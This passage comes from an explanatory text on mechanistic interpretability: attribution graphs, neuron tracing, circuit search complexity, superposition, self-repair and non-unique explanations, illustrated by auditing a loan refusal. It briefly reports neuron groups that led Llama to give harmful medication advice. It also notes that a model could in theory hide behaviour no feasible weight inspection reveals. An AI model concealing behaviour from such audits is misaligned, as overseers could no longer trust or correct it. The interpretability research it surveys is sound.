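
Four months later, the same group filled in part of the first gap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that an attention head gives every earlier position a score before it computes the weightings. The score comes from multiplying a vector for the current position, the query, with one for the earlier position, the key. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

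$$\text{score} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} q_i\, k_j\, \left(v_i^{\,T}\, W\, v_j\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here *q* and *k* are the activations of the features at the two positions, the vectors *v* are the features' patterns, and *W* is the head's fixed matrix. A large term means that this pair of features drew the head's attention to that position.

For the multiple-choice question, the heads that mattered gave high scores to positions with a feature for "correct answer". The scores were higher when features at the current position indicated that a multiple-choice answer was due. The "correct answer" features came partly from features for 1945 as the end of the war. Kamath and colleagues tested the role of the "correct answer" features by suppressing them on option B and activating them on option A or C, which changed the model's answer. They had suspected such a mechanism before but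 could not test it with the earlier graphs.

Another of their tests shows why a negative result from patching can mislead. When a story about an Aunt Sally breaks off after a second "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". When the researchers removed the feature for "name of an aunt or uncle" from the attention calculation, the model predicted generic names for aunts instead. But they had to remove it in roughly 3% to 10% of all heads at once. They think when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer compensates. When they froze the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to produce the same effect.

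For this extension, Kamath and colleagues gave up transcoders, because information can travel between features many layers apart through a huge number of combinations of heads. They instead broke down the residual stream into features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer and they can calculate how much each head contributed to it. But the effects that pass through the MLPs are no longer linear, so the edges may be hard to interpret or hold only for the exact prompt.

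Auditors also have no automatic way yet to find out why a head did not attend to other positions. How much a head attends to a position depends on that position's score relative to the others, so attention to it can rise because something lowered the other scores. In the loan example, the auditor might learn that a head attended to the debts because they were large but miss that another feature had lowered the payment record's score.

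### Tracing neurons directly

Another way to avoid the transcoder's errors is to trace the model's original neurons directly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The method runs the model normally, then works backwards from the output, treating every non-linear step as multiplication by whatever factor it had in that run. A single backward pass gives the approximate influence of every neuron. This method also freezes the attention weightings.

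The main test used sentences such as "The athlete that the managers", after which the model should prefer "like" to "likes". The researchers kept the most influential neurons and set all the others to their average values. They scored the result with a ratio of the same form as the patching formula:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{selected neurons only} - \text{no neurons}}{\text{full model} - \text{no neurons}}$$

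Each term is the average difference between the scores for the right and the wrong verb. About 200 neurons were enough for a ratio close to 1. Removing those neurons almost eliminated the preference for the right verb. These results are averages over many sentences built from templates, so they do not show that the neurons fully explain the verb in any one sentence.

Ameisen and colleagues found transcoder features much better than neurons, but they selected the neurons by activity. Arora and colleagues object that this was the wrong comparison because it ignores how much each neuron influences the output. When Arora and colleagues selected neurons by influence, the neurons did as well as features from sparse autoencoders, which are close relatives of transcoders. They did not test their method against Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders, so the dispute is not quite settled.

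If neurons are good enough for tracing, auditors could save a lot of work. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for Google's Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours on an H100, a powerful GPU. Neuron tracing needs no such training, and it uses the model's own parts instead of an imitation of them.

The result is still hard to read. For the question about Dallas, the method found 257 important neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups much like those in Haiku, including one for Texas and one for "say a capital". Changing the activations of any group except the one for "state" changed the model's first choice. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. The connections are a bigger problem, because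 in the verb test the researchers had to keep about 100,000 of them among the 1,000 most influential neurons to get faithfulness above 80%.

*ADAG* (2026), by Arora, Wu and colleagues in the same group, automates the sorting and labelling of neurons. It groups neurons that respond to the same words in the prompt and have similar effects on the output. One language model then writes a description of each group, and another predicts the group's behaviour from the description alone. For the questions about capitals, predictions from the automatic descriptions of what the groups respond to had an average correlation of 0.77 with the measured values, against 0.78 for descriptions written by people. For the groups' effects on the output, the correlation was 0.81 with automatic descriptions and 0.65 with human ones. The system also found groups of neurons through which a prompt got Llama 3.1 8B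 to give harmful medical advice, and adjusting them changed the model's behaviour.

### Use on larger and newer models

Other groups have reproduced the method, mostly on much smaller models than Haiku. A joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations describes replications on models such as Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3 4B and the much older GPT-2. The graphs were generally sensible, and Gemma again reached the answer to the question about Dallas partly through an intermediate step representing Texas. But the mechanisms were often less interesting than Haiku's, and error terms blocked many of the traces.

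The review also notes that an attribution graph records only one execution, so it can show how the model added two particular numbers but not how it adds numbers in general. Only one execution matters to the refused applicant, but an auditor who wants to know whether the bank treats other applicants the same way would need many graphs, and there is no established method for merging them.

The tools have become easy to get. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of language models, offers tracing for Qwen3 1.7B that also covers why attention goes where it does. Its users had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs by the time of the joint review. Arora and colleagues repeated their automated analysis on Qwen3 32B, which is larger than the models in these replications but far smaller than the largest open-weight models.

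Claude 3.5 Haiku, the commercial model in Anthropic's two papers of March 2025, was released in October 2024 and was small for its time. In principle, the method could also be applied to larger and newer models, and a developer could use it on its latest systems without publishing the graphs. An outside auditor could not do this with a closed model, because only the developer has the activations needed to train a transcoder or trace the neurons.

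## How size multiplies the steps to be traced

The randomness in a language model's output does not prevent tracing, although people sometimes say it does. The forward pass involves no chance. The software introduces chance only afterwards, when it draws a token, and a saved seed makes that draw repeatable.

An auditor with white-box access can also record the whole calculation easily, though the record is hard to interpret. For a model like Gaperon, with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, saving the vector at every position after each attention and MLP block takes about 50 megabytes for a 100-token prompt in a 16-bit format. The auditor can recompute everything else from those vectors and the weights.

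### Ten thousand plain questions

A calculation can be too long to follow even if every step has a plain meaning. Suppose the bank replaces its five-rule tree with a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on each application. If there are 500 trees and each applies 20 yes-or-no tests, one decision takes 500 × 20 = 10,000 comparisons. Each comparison is as clear as "Do debt payments exceed 40% of income?", and an auditor checking one a second could finish in 2 hours and 47 minutes. The auditor would then know that, say, 270 trees voted to refuse and 230 to approve, but would still have no short explanation for the refusal.

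The forest lacks simulatability, which *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) defines as a person's ability to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. A model can be far larger than the calculation behind any one prediction. A full tree of depth 20 has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 endpoints, but each application follows a single path of 20 questions. The refused applicant could check her own path in a minute, but an auditor who wanted to know how the tree treats everyone would have to read all of it.

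Lipton leaves "reasonable" open but points out that human abilities limit how much people can disagree about it. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) sets the limit for a tree at two questions deep with four endpoints. That seems too strict, since a loan officer can easily follow the bank's original tree, which is up to four questions deep and has six endpoints. But 10,000 comparisons are too many by any sensible standard. Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently interpretable, since a deep enough tree can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

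The forest is still decomposable, meaning that each part makes sense by itself. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) observes that some computationally complex models still let people study the effect of each input separately. Software could list every question in the forest that mentions the applicant's postcode, for example. An auditor of a language model has far more steps to trace, and none of them has a label like "postcode".

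### Counting the steps in a language model

Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, represent a forward pass as a graph. Each node is the vector at one position in the text, either at the start or after an attention or MLP block. Each edge is one contribution to such a vector:

- An attention edge is what one head brings to a position from that position or an earlier one.
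- An MLP edge is what the MLP block adds.
- A residual edge carries the existing vector forward.

For a model with 32 layers, 32 attention heads per layer and a prompt of 100 tokens, they count 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges. The number of nodes is simple to derive. There are 100 vectors at the start, one for each token. Each of the first 31 layers adds two per position, or 200. In the last layer, only the final position affects the next token, so that layer adds two:

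$$100 + 31 \times 200 + 2 = 6{,}302$$

Most of the edges come from attention. The first token can receive information from one position (its own), the second from two and the last from 100, and 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050. With 32 heads, that makes 32 × 5,050 = 161,600 attention edges per layer. Each position also has one MLP edge and two residual edges, which adds 300. In the last layer, the final position has 32 × 100 attention edges and three others, or 3,203 in all:

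$$31 \times (32 \times 5{,}050 + 300) + 3{,}203 = 5{,}022{,}103$$

Even this count is coarse, because a single MLP edge represents the computation of thousands of neurons and each attention edge carries a vector of thousands of numbers.

The number of attention edges grows with the square of the prompt's length, because a prompt of *n* tokens has *n*(*n* + 1)/2 pairs of positions instead of 5,050. The same formula gives the following totals for longer prompts, if every head can read from every earlier position:

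| Tokens | Edges | Time to read them at one per second |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.02 million | 58 days |
| 1,000 | 497 million | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 49.6 billion | 1,570 years |
| 100,000 | 4.96 trillion | 157,000 years |

The loan application and the lending policy might fill 1,000 tokens or more, and 100,000 tokens is roughly the length of a novel. Each total in the table is for choosing one token. A long chain of thought adds tokens, which moves the calculation further down the table.

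### How few edges are enough

Most of these edges probably contribute very little. To find out how many the model needs, Kervadec and colleagues developed a method called s-Trace, where *s* is the number of edges the researcher is willing to keep:

1. Run the model once and give each edge a score. The score is the size of the vector it carries (the sum of its absolute values), as a share of the total arriving at the same node.
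2. Start at the last node, whose vector determines the next token, and add the incoming edge with the highest score. The edges that lead into the newly reached node now become available too.
3. Keep adding the available edge with the highest score until there are *s* edges.
4. Run the model again with every other edge set to zero, and compare the probabilities with the original ones.

The measure of error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability over all tokens *v*:

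$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{v} \lvert P(v) - \hat{P}(v) \rvert$$

If the full model gives "Refuse" 73% and "Approve" 27%, and the selected edges alone give 60% and 40%, the distance is (0.13 + 0.13) / 2 = 0.13.

The experiment covered ten open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 5,000 passages from Wikipedia, about 40 words long on average. The results were similar across the models. The middle column below converts the shares into numbers of edges for the 100-token example:

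| Share of edges kept | Edges | What they recover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 502 | Little, as the error is still high |
| 0.1% | 5,022 | The most likely next token |
| 1% | 50,221 | The top tokens that together hold 40–60% of the probability |

Matching the full set of probabilities more closely took about ten times as many edges again, which would be around 500,000 in the example. If the bank always takes the most probable token, about 5,000 edges might be enough to reproduce "Refuse", and an auditor who looked at each for one second would finish in under an hour and a half. If the bank samples, the applicant's chance of approval depends on the probabilities themselves, and reproducing them closely would take a much larger subset.

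These shares come from short passages, and nobody knows whether they hold for long prompts. If 0.1% of edges were still needed at 100,000 tokens, the smallest useful subset would contain about 5 billion edges.

Much of the subset may also have little to do with the case being audited. At the 0.1% level in Qwen3-14B, a fifth of the model's components accounted for four fifths of the edges across all passages. About 80% of the edges were in the earlier layers, where Kervadec and colleagues think the model may be doing things like assembling words from tokens. An auditor who read 5,000 edges behind a loan refusal might therefore spend most of the time on general language processing and have trouble spotting the few steps where the model weighed the applicant's debts.

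The method also selects edges by size, but a large contribution is not necessarily important, since two large vectors can cancel out. Kervadec and colleagues accept that their scores do not guarantee a causal effect. They treat the results as an upper limit on the size of the smallest faithful subset, since a better search might find a smaller one. Setting edges to zero can also put a model into states it never reaches in normal use. Still, s-Trace needed fewer edges than a random selection that favoured MLP and residual edges. When the researchers removed only the selected attention and MLP edges from the full model, the output soon became badly wrong.

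With a 13-billion-parameter model on one GPU, selecting subsets of edges for 100 passages took about three hours, but testing them at all 26 sizes took 32 hours.

### Short graphs and complete graphs

Attribution graphs use features in place of raw vectors, which gives a person a better chance of understanding each node. But the graphs start out much too large to read. Ameisen and colleagues report that a graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Their software keeps the nodes that together account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, and then the most influential edges between them. This usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

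Pruning further makes the graph shorter but less complete. They pruned one graph, for a prompt in which the model completes an acronym, to four different sizes. In the completeness scores below, everything the software has pruned counts as missing, along with the error terms:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 27 nodes to 55 raises completeness by 12 points, but the last 99 nodes add only four. The reader's work grows faster than the number of nodes, because the reader also has to follow the connections between them. There are 1,485 possible pairs among 55 nodes and 27,730 among 236.

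A graph of 55 nodes is a reasonable compromise for someone who wants the gist of a mechanism. It is riskier in a discrimination dispute, because the software prunes the weakest influences first, and a weak influence can decide a close case. Suppose "Refuse" beats "Approve" by 0.2 points, and the surname added 0.3 points to that lead while dozens of other details each moved it up or down by several points. The surname's share of the total influence would be small, so the pruned graph might omit it, even though the model would have approved the loan without it.

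The chains in these graphs are often short. In a graph for a question about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the answer had only 2.3 links. Tracing them still takes time because so many paths run side by side, and because people have to label the features, group similar ones and test the result. In March 2025, Anthropic estimated that this took a few hours of human effort per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words.

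The bank could spend a few hours tracing one disputed loan decision. Tracing all 200,000 applications it receives each year, at three hours each, would take 600,000 hours, or the work of about 350 full-time analysts. The total would be higher if a loan application took longer to trace than a short sentence.

### The search for the shortest trace

Better software could shorten the work by finding smaller subsets, but there may be a limit to what it can guarantee. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how hard such searches are in principle.

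They define a sufficient circuit as a set of neurons that reproduces the model's output when all other neurons are removed. One of their problems is to find a sufficient circuit of at most *u* neurons for a given network and input, or to report that none exists. In the loan example, an auditor might ask whether any 50 neurons are enough to produce "Refuse". Checking one proposed set takes a single run of the model. But a network of *n* neurons has 2ⁿ possible sets, which for 300 neurons is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

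Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem and many related ones are NP-hard. Unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no algorithm, even one that avoids trying every possibility, can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. The problems remain hard for networks with few layers. Many remain hard even if we accept an answer that is close to the smallest circuit, or one that is only probably right.

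A "quasi-minimal" circuit is much easier to find than a minimal one. It is sufficient and contains at least one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal stops the circuit from working, but it may also contain neurons that do nothing useful. An auditor can find such a circuit by removing neurons from the full network one at a time. The full network gives the right output and, in any interesting case, an empty one doesn't, so some removal must change the output. The neuron removed in that step is a breaking point, and the circuit is the set of neurons that remained just before it was removed. For 300 neurons, this takes at most 300 tests. The auditor learns that one neuron is indispensable to that circuit, but the circuit may still be large.

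The hardness results concern the worst case. Any fast algorithm would fail on some networks, but the networks people actually train may be easier. Companies solve large scheduling problems every day, although scheduling in general is NP-hard. Adolfi and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that too little is known about real networks to justify more favourable assumptions. They also cite experiments in which existing search methods disagreed with one another or found circuits that did not behave like the model. Those failures could come from the hardness of the problem or from poor methods. The proofs also apply to the individual neurons of plain multi-layer perceptrons, which are only one component of a transformer.

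An auditor also rarely needs the smallest circuit, and loses little if the software finds 200 neurons where 180 would have been enough. The theorems matter more for negative claims. If the bank told a court that its model's decision had no simple explanation, there might be no feasible way to check.

### Letting an AI do the reading

If people are too slow to read these graphs, language models might read them instead. Arora and colleagues argue that language models will be essential to interpretability even if researchers fully solve the reverse-engineering problem, because someone still has to translate the result into words people understand.

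The scores that put the ADAG system level with or ahead of a human expert came from a language model called the simulator. Its task was to reconstruct how the group of neurons had behaved, using only the text and a description.

The comparison with the expert was biased towards the automatic descriptions, because it used the best of 20 for each group, chosen by the same score used in the comparison. The averages also hide large differences between groups. The automatic description of what activates the neurons that make the model say "Austin" scored 0.44, against 0.67 for the human one, while for the "Dallas" group the automatic description scored 0.94 and the human one 0.78. A person still had to choose the number of groups.

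When the researchers switched off groups of neurons, some of the effects matched the groups' descriptions well. Setting a group labelled "capital city first token" to zero changed Llama's top answer to the question about Dallas from "Austin" to "Texas".

A harder test used a prompt from someone in a hurry who has five pills left over and can't remember which to take next. The model sometimes recommends taking all five at once. ADAG sorted the neurons involved into 20 groups, and the researchers set each group to zero or doubled its activity and generated 50 replies. Without any intervention, 28% of the replies were harmful. Five of the groups show how far a label can be trusted:

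| Automatic label | Harmful replies with the group off | Harmful replies with the group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

Switching off the neuron group labeled "pills safety redirect" made the model much more dangerous, as its name suggests. The group "ridiculous-to-introductory" responds to the word "ridiculous" in the user's complaint about earlier advice, and it had a strong effect that few people would have guessed. Although "medication safety deflection" sounds protective, switching it off eliminated the harmful replies, while switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them. Arora and colleagues think that "urgent medication reminders" has more to do with following instructions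 in general. The labels describe what activates the neurons and how they affect the first token of the reply, so even an accurate label may mislead a reader about the advice that follows.

All five labels could have seemed reasonable to an auditor who only read them, so asking people whether an AI reader's descriptions are convincing is a poor way to check it. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal gave people five kinds of explanation and measured whether these helped them predict a model's output. This is a looser kind of simulatability than Lipton's, because the person only has to predict the output, not work through the steps. Only two of the five methods clearly helped, and each did so in only some of the tests. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help.

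ADAG's scores avoid that problem by testing predictions, but a language model makes the predictions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such simulators can bypass the explanations they are supposed to test. For example, a simulator given a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas can guess that some neurons promote "Austin", regardless of the description. An auditor could give the simulator an empty or deliberately wrong description and see how far the score falls. If the score barely changes, it reveals little about the description.

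Human readers need checking as well. Ameisen and colleagues say they made many mistakes when they labelled Haiku's addition features from text examples alone. For instance, they thought the feature for adding 6 and 9 represented any sum ending in 5. They found the error because they could run all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when the feature was active. The same check wouldn't work for a model that assesses loans, because nobody can run every possible application.

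Intervening on the model is a better check for both kinds of reader, because the outcome does not depend on who wrote the label. In the experiment with the pills, a language model also judged whether the replies were harmful, but a person could have done that. Reading 50 short replies takes less than an hour and requires no knowledge of neurons.

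## Why the steps are hard to interpret and explanations are not unique

Even if software cut the trace of the loan refusal to its 50 most important steps, those steps would still be numbers without labels. Often no single label would fit, because one neuron helps represent many concepts.

### Three concepts in two neurons

The usual explanation for this is superposition. As Ameisen and colleagues describe it, a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Two neurons and three features are enough to show how this works. Say the features are "high debts", "short time in the job" and "missed payment". The model can give each one its own direction in a plane, with 120 degrees between them:

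$$\text{debts} = (1,\ 0) \qquad \text{job} = (-0.5,\ 0.87) \qquad \text{payment} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. If high debts are the only feature present, the two activations are (1, 0). Reading "debts" gives 1. Reading "job" gives 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and so does reading "payment". A threshold at zero removes these unwanted negative values, called interference, so the model can recover the right feature.

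The refused applicant has both high debts and a short time in her job, so the neurons hold the sum of two directions, (0.5, 0.87). "Debts" and "job" now each read 0.5, and "payment" reads −1. After the threshold, only the two correct features remain, at half strength. If an applicant has all three problems, the directions cancel and the neurons hold (0, 0), the same as for someone with none. The scheme therefore works only if the features rarely occur together.

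Neither neuron means anything by itself. If the first one's value is −0.5, the applicant may have started their job recently or missed a payment.

Real models have many more dimensions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64, or 0.016, compared with 0.5 in the example. A model can therefore store many more features than it has neurons, with little interference between any two. The interference still adds up, and with 100 other features active in random directions, it would typically be around 0.16.

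### Why larger dictionaries split concepts

Researchers try to undo superposition with sparse dictionaries, the family of methods that includes transcoders. A dictionary is a long list of directions, and software uses a few of them to rebuild each vector *c* that a layer adds to the residual stream:

$$c = e + \beta_1 v_1 + \beta_2 v_2 + \dots + \beta_k v_k$$

Each *v* is a feature's direction, each β is how active that feature is, and *e* is the error term. The number of active features, *k*, is usually below 500.

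The training penalty on active features helps to separate concepts, but it can also produce features that are too specific. Rebuilding the applicant's vector, (0.5, 0.87), takes two features, "debts" and "job". A larger dictionary can add a fourth direction, exactly halfway between those two, that rebuilds the vector by itself and means "high debts and a short time in the job". When the dictionary uses this feature, the "debts" feature is no longer active for this applicant, although her debts are high. An auditor who searched for refusals involving the "debts" feature would miss hers.

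Ameisen and colleagues call the general problem feature splitting. They use "feature absorption" for cases in which a broad feature excludes something that a more specific feature covers, such as a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles. They also wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". A true "say during" feature would be active on all of them, but they found no such feature. Features became less general as the transcoder grew, but a smaller transcoder captures less of the computation. Grouping related features by hand, as the researchers did for their graphs, avoids this tradeoff but is slow and probably loses information. Others have proposed dictionaries that contain both broad and narrow features.

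A feature can also be correct but short-lived. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of the seven model families studied, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' additions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite directions. The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger later, so the models learned it. It was more frequent on numbers, dates and punctuation, which are common in loan applications.

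Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer produces candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. If so, an auditor who finds a "missed payment" feature in layer 14 can't assume that it affected the refusal, because layer 15 may have removed it.

### When removing a part changes nothing

An auditor could ignore what the model's parts mean and ask only which ones the refusal depended on. But removing parts one at a time can wrongly suggest that none of them mattered, as with the two attention heads that both passed on the debt figure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reduces this problem to two parts, A and B, that copy the same input and feed an OR gate, which outputs 1 if either of them is 1.

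Suppose a system refuses applicants whose debts exceed 40% of their income, and the whole mechanism consists of two parts that each apply this rule. Removing either part alone doesn't change the output, so testing parts one at a time misses the mechanism. Removing parts in pairs would reveal it, but a system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs, and even this test would fail if a third part applied the same rule.

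If either A or B is enough to produce the output, switching off both and restoring one would show that the restored part matters. But if the output needs both A *and* B, restoring only one does nothing, while removing either one reveals its role. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) therefore combines restoring parts with removing them. In its tests, circuits found by the combined search varied less across random seeds than circuits found by removal alone.

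In language models, the second copy may not be visible beforehand. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport a person plays. They overwrote the output of one attention layer at a time with values from other prompts. In some cases, a later attention layer then contributed more than usual. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less than usual. For middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. Researchers call this self-repair.

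One earlier theory was that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, causes this repair, but this model was trained without it. Researchers still don't know why models repair damage that never occurs in normal use.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models of several sizes and families self-repair on ordinary text when a single attention head is removed. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. Later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. The repair was usually partial, and it varied so much between tokens that an auditor could not correct for it with a fixed percentage. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, and the model's prediction improved.

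Some of the repair comes from normalisation and needs no backup part at all. Removing a head often makes the final vector smaller, so the model divides it by a smaller number, *S′* instead of *S*, and everything else counts for more:

$$\text{change in score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) \times \text{score} + \frac{S}{S'} \times \text{change in direct effect}$$

With an original score of 15, a ratio of 1.02 and a lost direct effect of 0.5, the change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this step.

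"Repair" may also be the wrong word for some of the rest. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that certain heads oppose the main ones even in the undamaged model. If a head adds 0.5 and an opposing head subtracts 0.3 in response, removing the first head removes both effects, so the score falls by only 0.2 even though no other head compensates. Repair and this loss of opposition can occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads one by one from Pythia-410M, a small open model, and found that the contribution of the backup heads grew while the opposition from other heads fell almost to zero.

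Auditors can find backups if they already know the main parts. Researchers had documented eight backup heads among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first ranked the heads by the damage from removing each one alone. A known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a random ranking. The paper then removed the three main heads and ranked the others by how much their effect grew, which raised the figure to 94%.

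For the refused applicant, only the part that acted matters. But to stop the surname from affecting decisions, the bank also has to disable the backup that would have taken over.

### Many perfect explanations of one network

Even if an auditor could test every possible combination of parts, several explanations might pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this with a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

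There are many ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "1 then 0", check for "0 then 1", and accept either. The answers always agree, but the intermediate steps differ. The researchers looked for the network's method from two directions:

- **Circuit first.** They ran the possible subsets of the network as if each were a complete network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates that fit their activations. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent sets of labels, which makes 45,543 explanations.
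- **Algorithm first.** They took two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that could hold the intermediate steps. To pass, a place had to survive an interchange test, in which researchers patch the same step in both the algorithm and the network and check that the two outputs still agree. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 mappings between them.

Most of these explanations contradict one another, but some of the differences are unimportant. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that one can always turn a faithful circuit into another by describing it in different coordinates or by adding a variable that has no effect on the output.

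Networks that behave identically can also use different mechanisms. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 small networks that had learned to track, with 100% accuracy, whether the number of 1s in a sequence was odd or even. The smallest group of units that carried the answer had two units in 10 networks, three units in 19 networks and four units in one network.

Larger models are harder to search, but *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) ran a limited search. In language models from three families, it tested every subset of the neurons that an ordinary analysis would report for a question. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. If that holds for loans, rival explanations will be most frequent in close decisions, which applicants have most reason to dispute. Two ways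 of testing the neurons, setting them to zero and replacing their values with ones from other prompts, also led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

This matters more when a company submits an explanation as evidence than when a researcher publishes one. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines that situation and finds that the competing circuits were not functionally interchangeable. If several circuits pass the usual tests, a bank could submit one that happens to leave out the surname.

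### A mapping that does the work itself

The algorithm-first search has a further weakness. Instead of matching each step of an algorithm to particular neurons, researchers can transform the activations and look for the step in the result. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this transformation can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task can pass the interchange test on any network that performs the task. The proof makes some technical assumptions, chiefly that every layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has some state that produces it.

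Because the activations still determine the whole input, a complicated transformation can compute the algorithm's answer and then set the activations so that the network gives that answer. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the transformation performed.

Sutter and colleagues tested this on sentences like "Anna and Ben went to the bank. Ben gave the form to", which should continue with "Anna". The algorithm's one intermediate step was to record the order of the names. With flexible transformations, it scored 100% on the interchange test even in language models with random weights. Those models had learned nothing, so the score could not be evidence about how they solved the task.

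### Ways to narrow the choice

The simplest remedy is to restrict the transformation, usually to linear ones, which can rotate the activations but not bend them. In the same experiment, linear transformations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's ability during training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't justify it formally. There is evidence that models represent some concepts non-linearly. The linear transformations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have supplied part of the answer.

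Testing explanations on new cases is more demanding. When the test sentences contained names that had not appeared during the search, the flexible transformations failed. New interventions can be just as useful as new inputs, as the OR gate shows. Suppose the applicant's debts are over the limit and the auditor is considering three explanations:

| Experiment | Actual system | "Only A matters" | "Only B matters" | "Either is enough" |
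|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Switch off A | Refuse | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| Switch off B | Refuse | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |

All three explanations fit the original refusal. Choosing the smallest would not help, because "only A" and "only B" are equally small and both wrong. Testing their predictions under the two interventions leaves only the right one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves this for the two-part example, but a large model allows far too many interventions to try them all.

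An explanation may not have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues mention classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that assume different underlying quantities but predict identical results. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the model. This standard is reasonable for some disagreements about the loan. If two explanations differ over how the model calculates the debt ratio but agree that the surname had no effect, the applicant could accept either. But she needs to know which is right if they disagree about the surname.

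All these remedies work less well against deliberate concealment, because a model can in theory contain hidden behaviour that no feasible inspection of its weights would reveal.

### Different prompts, different circuits

Some of the variation between circuits reflects real differences in how the model works rather than ambiguous tests. Researchers usually look for one circuit per task by averaging over many prompts. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples with equivalent ones can change the resulting circuit substantially. In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) suspected that this was partly because the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts.

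Their method, ACC++, needs only one forward pass per prompt. For each attention head that contributed to the answer, it finds a small set of incoming signals without which the head would have attended much less to a given position. It then traces the sources of those signals backwards in the same way. The researchers used 3,000 prompts of the "Anna and Ben" type, with 100 examples for each combination of two name orders and 15 wordings. They compared the circuits for the prompts that each model answered correctly.

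None of the three models used a single circuit for the task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two families, depending on whether a sentence in which Ben hands something over began "Anna and Ben" or "Ben and Anna". In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, the circuits grouped mainly by wording, such as the opening clause. In Gemma-2 2B, they grouped only weakly by name order or wording. The families were clearest when Franco and colleagues compared the signals as well as the components, so an auditor who compared only lists of attention heads might miss them.

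The conference version of the work, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, adds a test in four languages. The models reused components across languages, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language.

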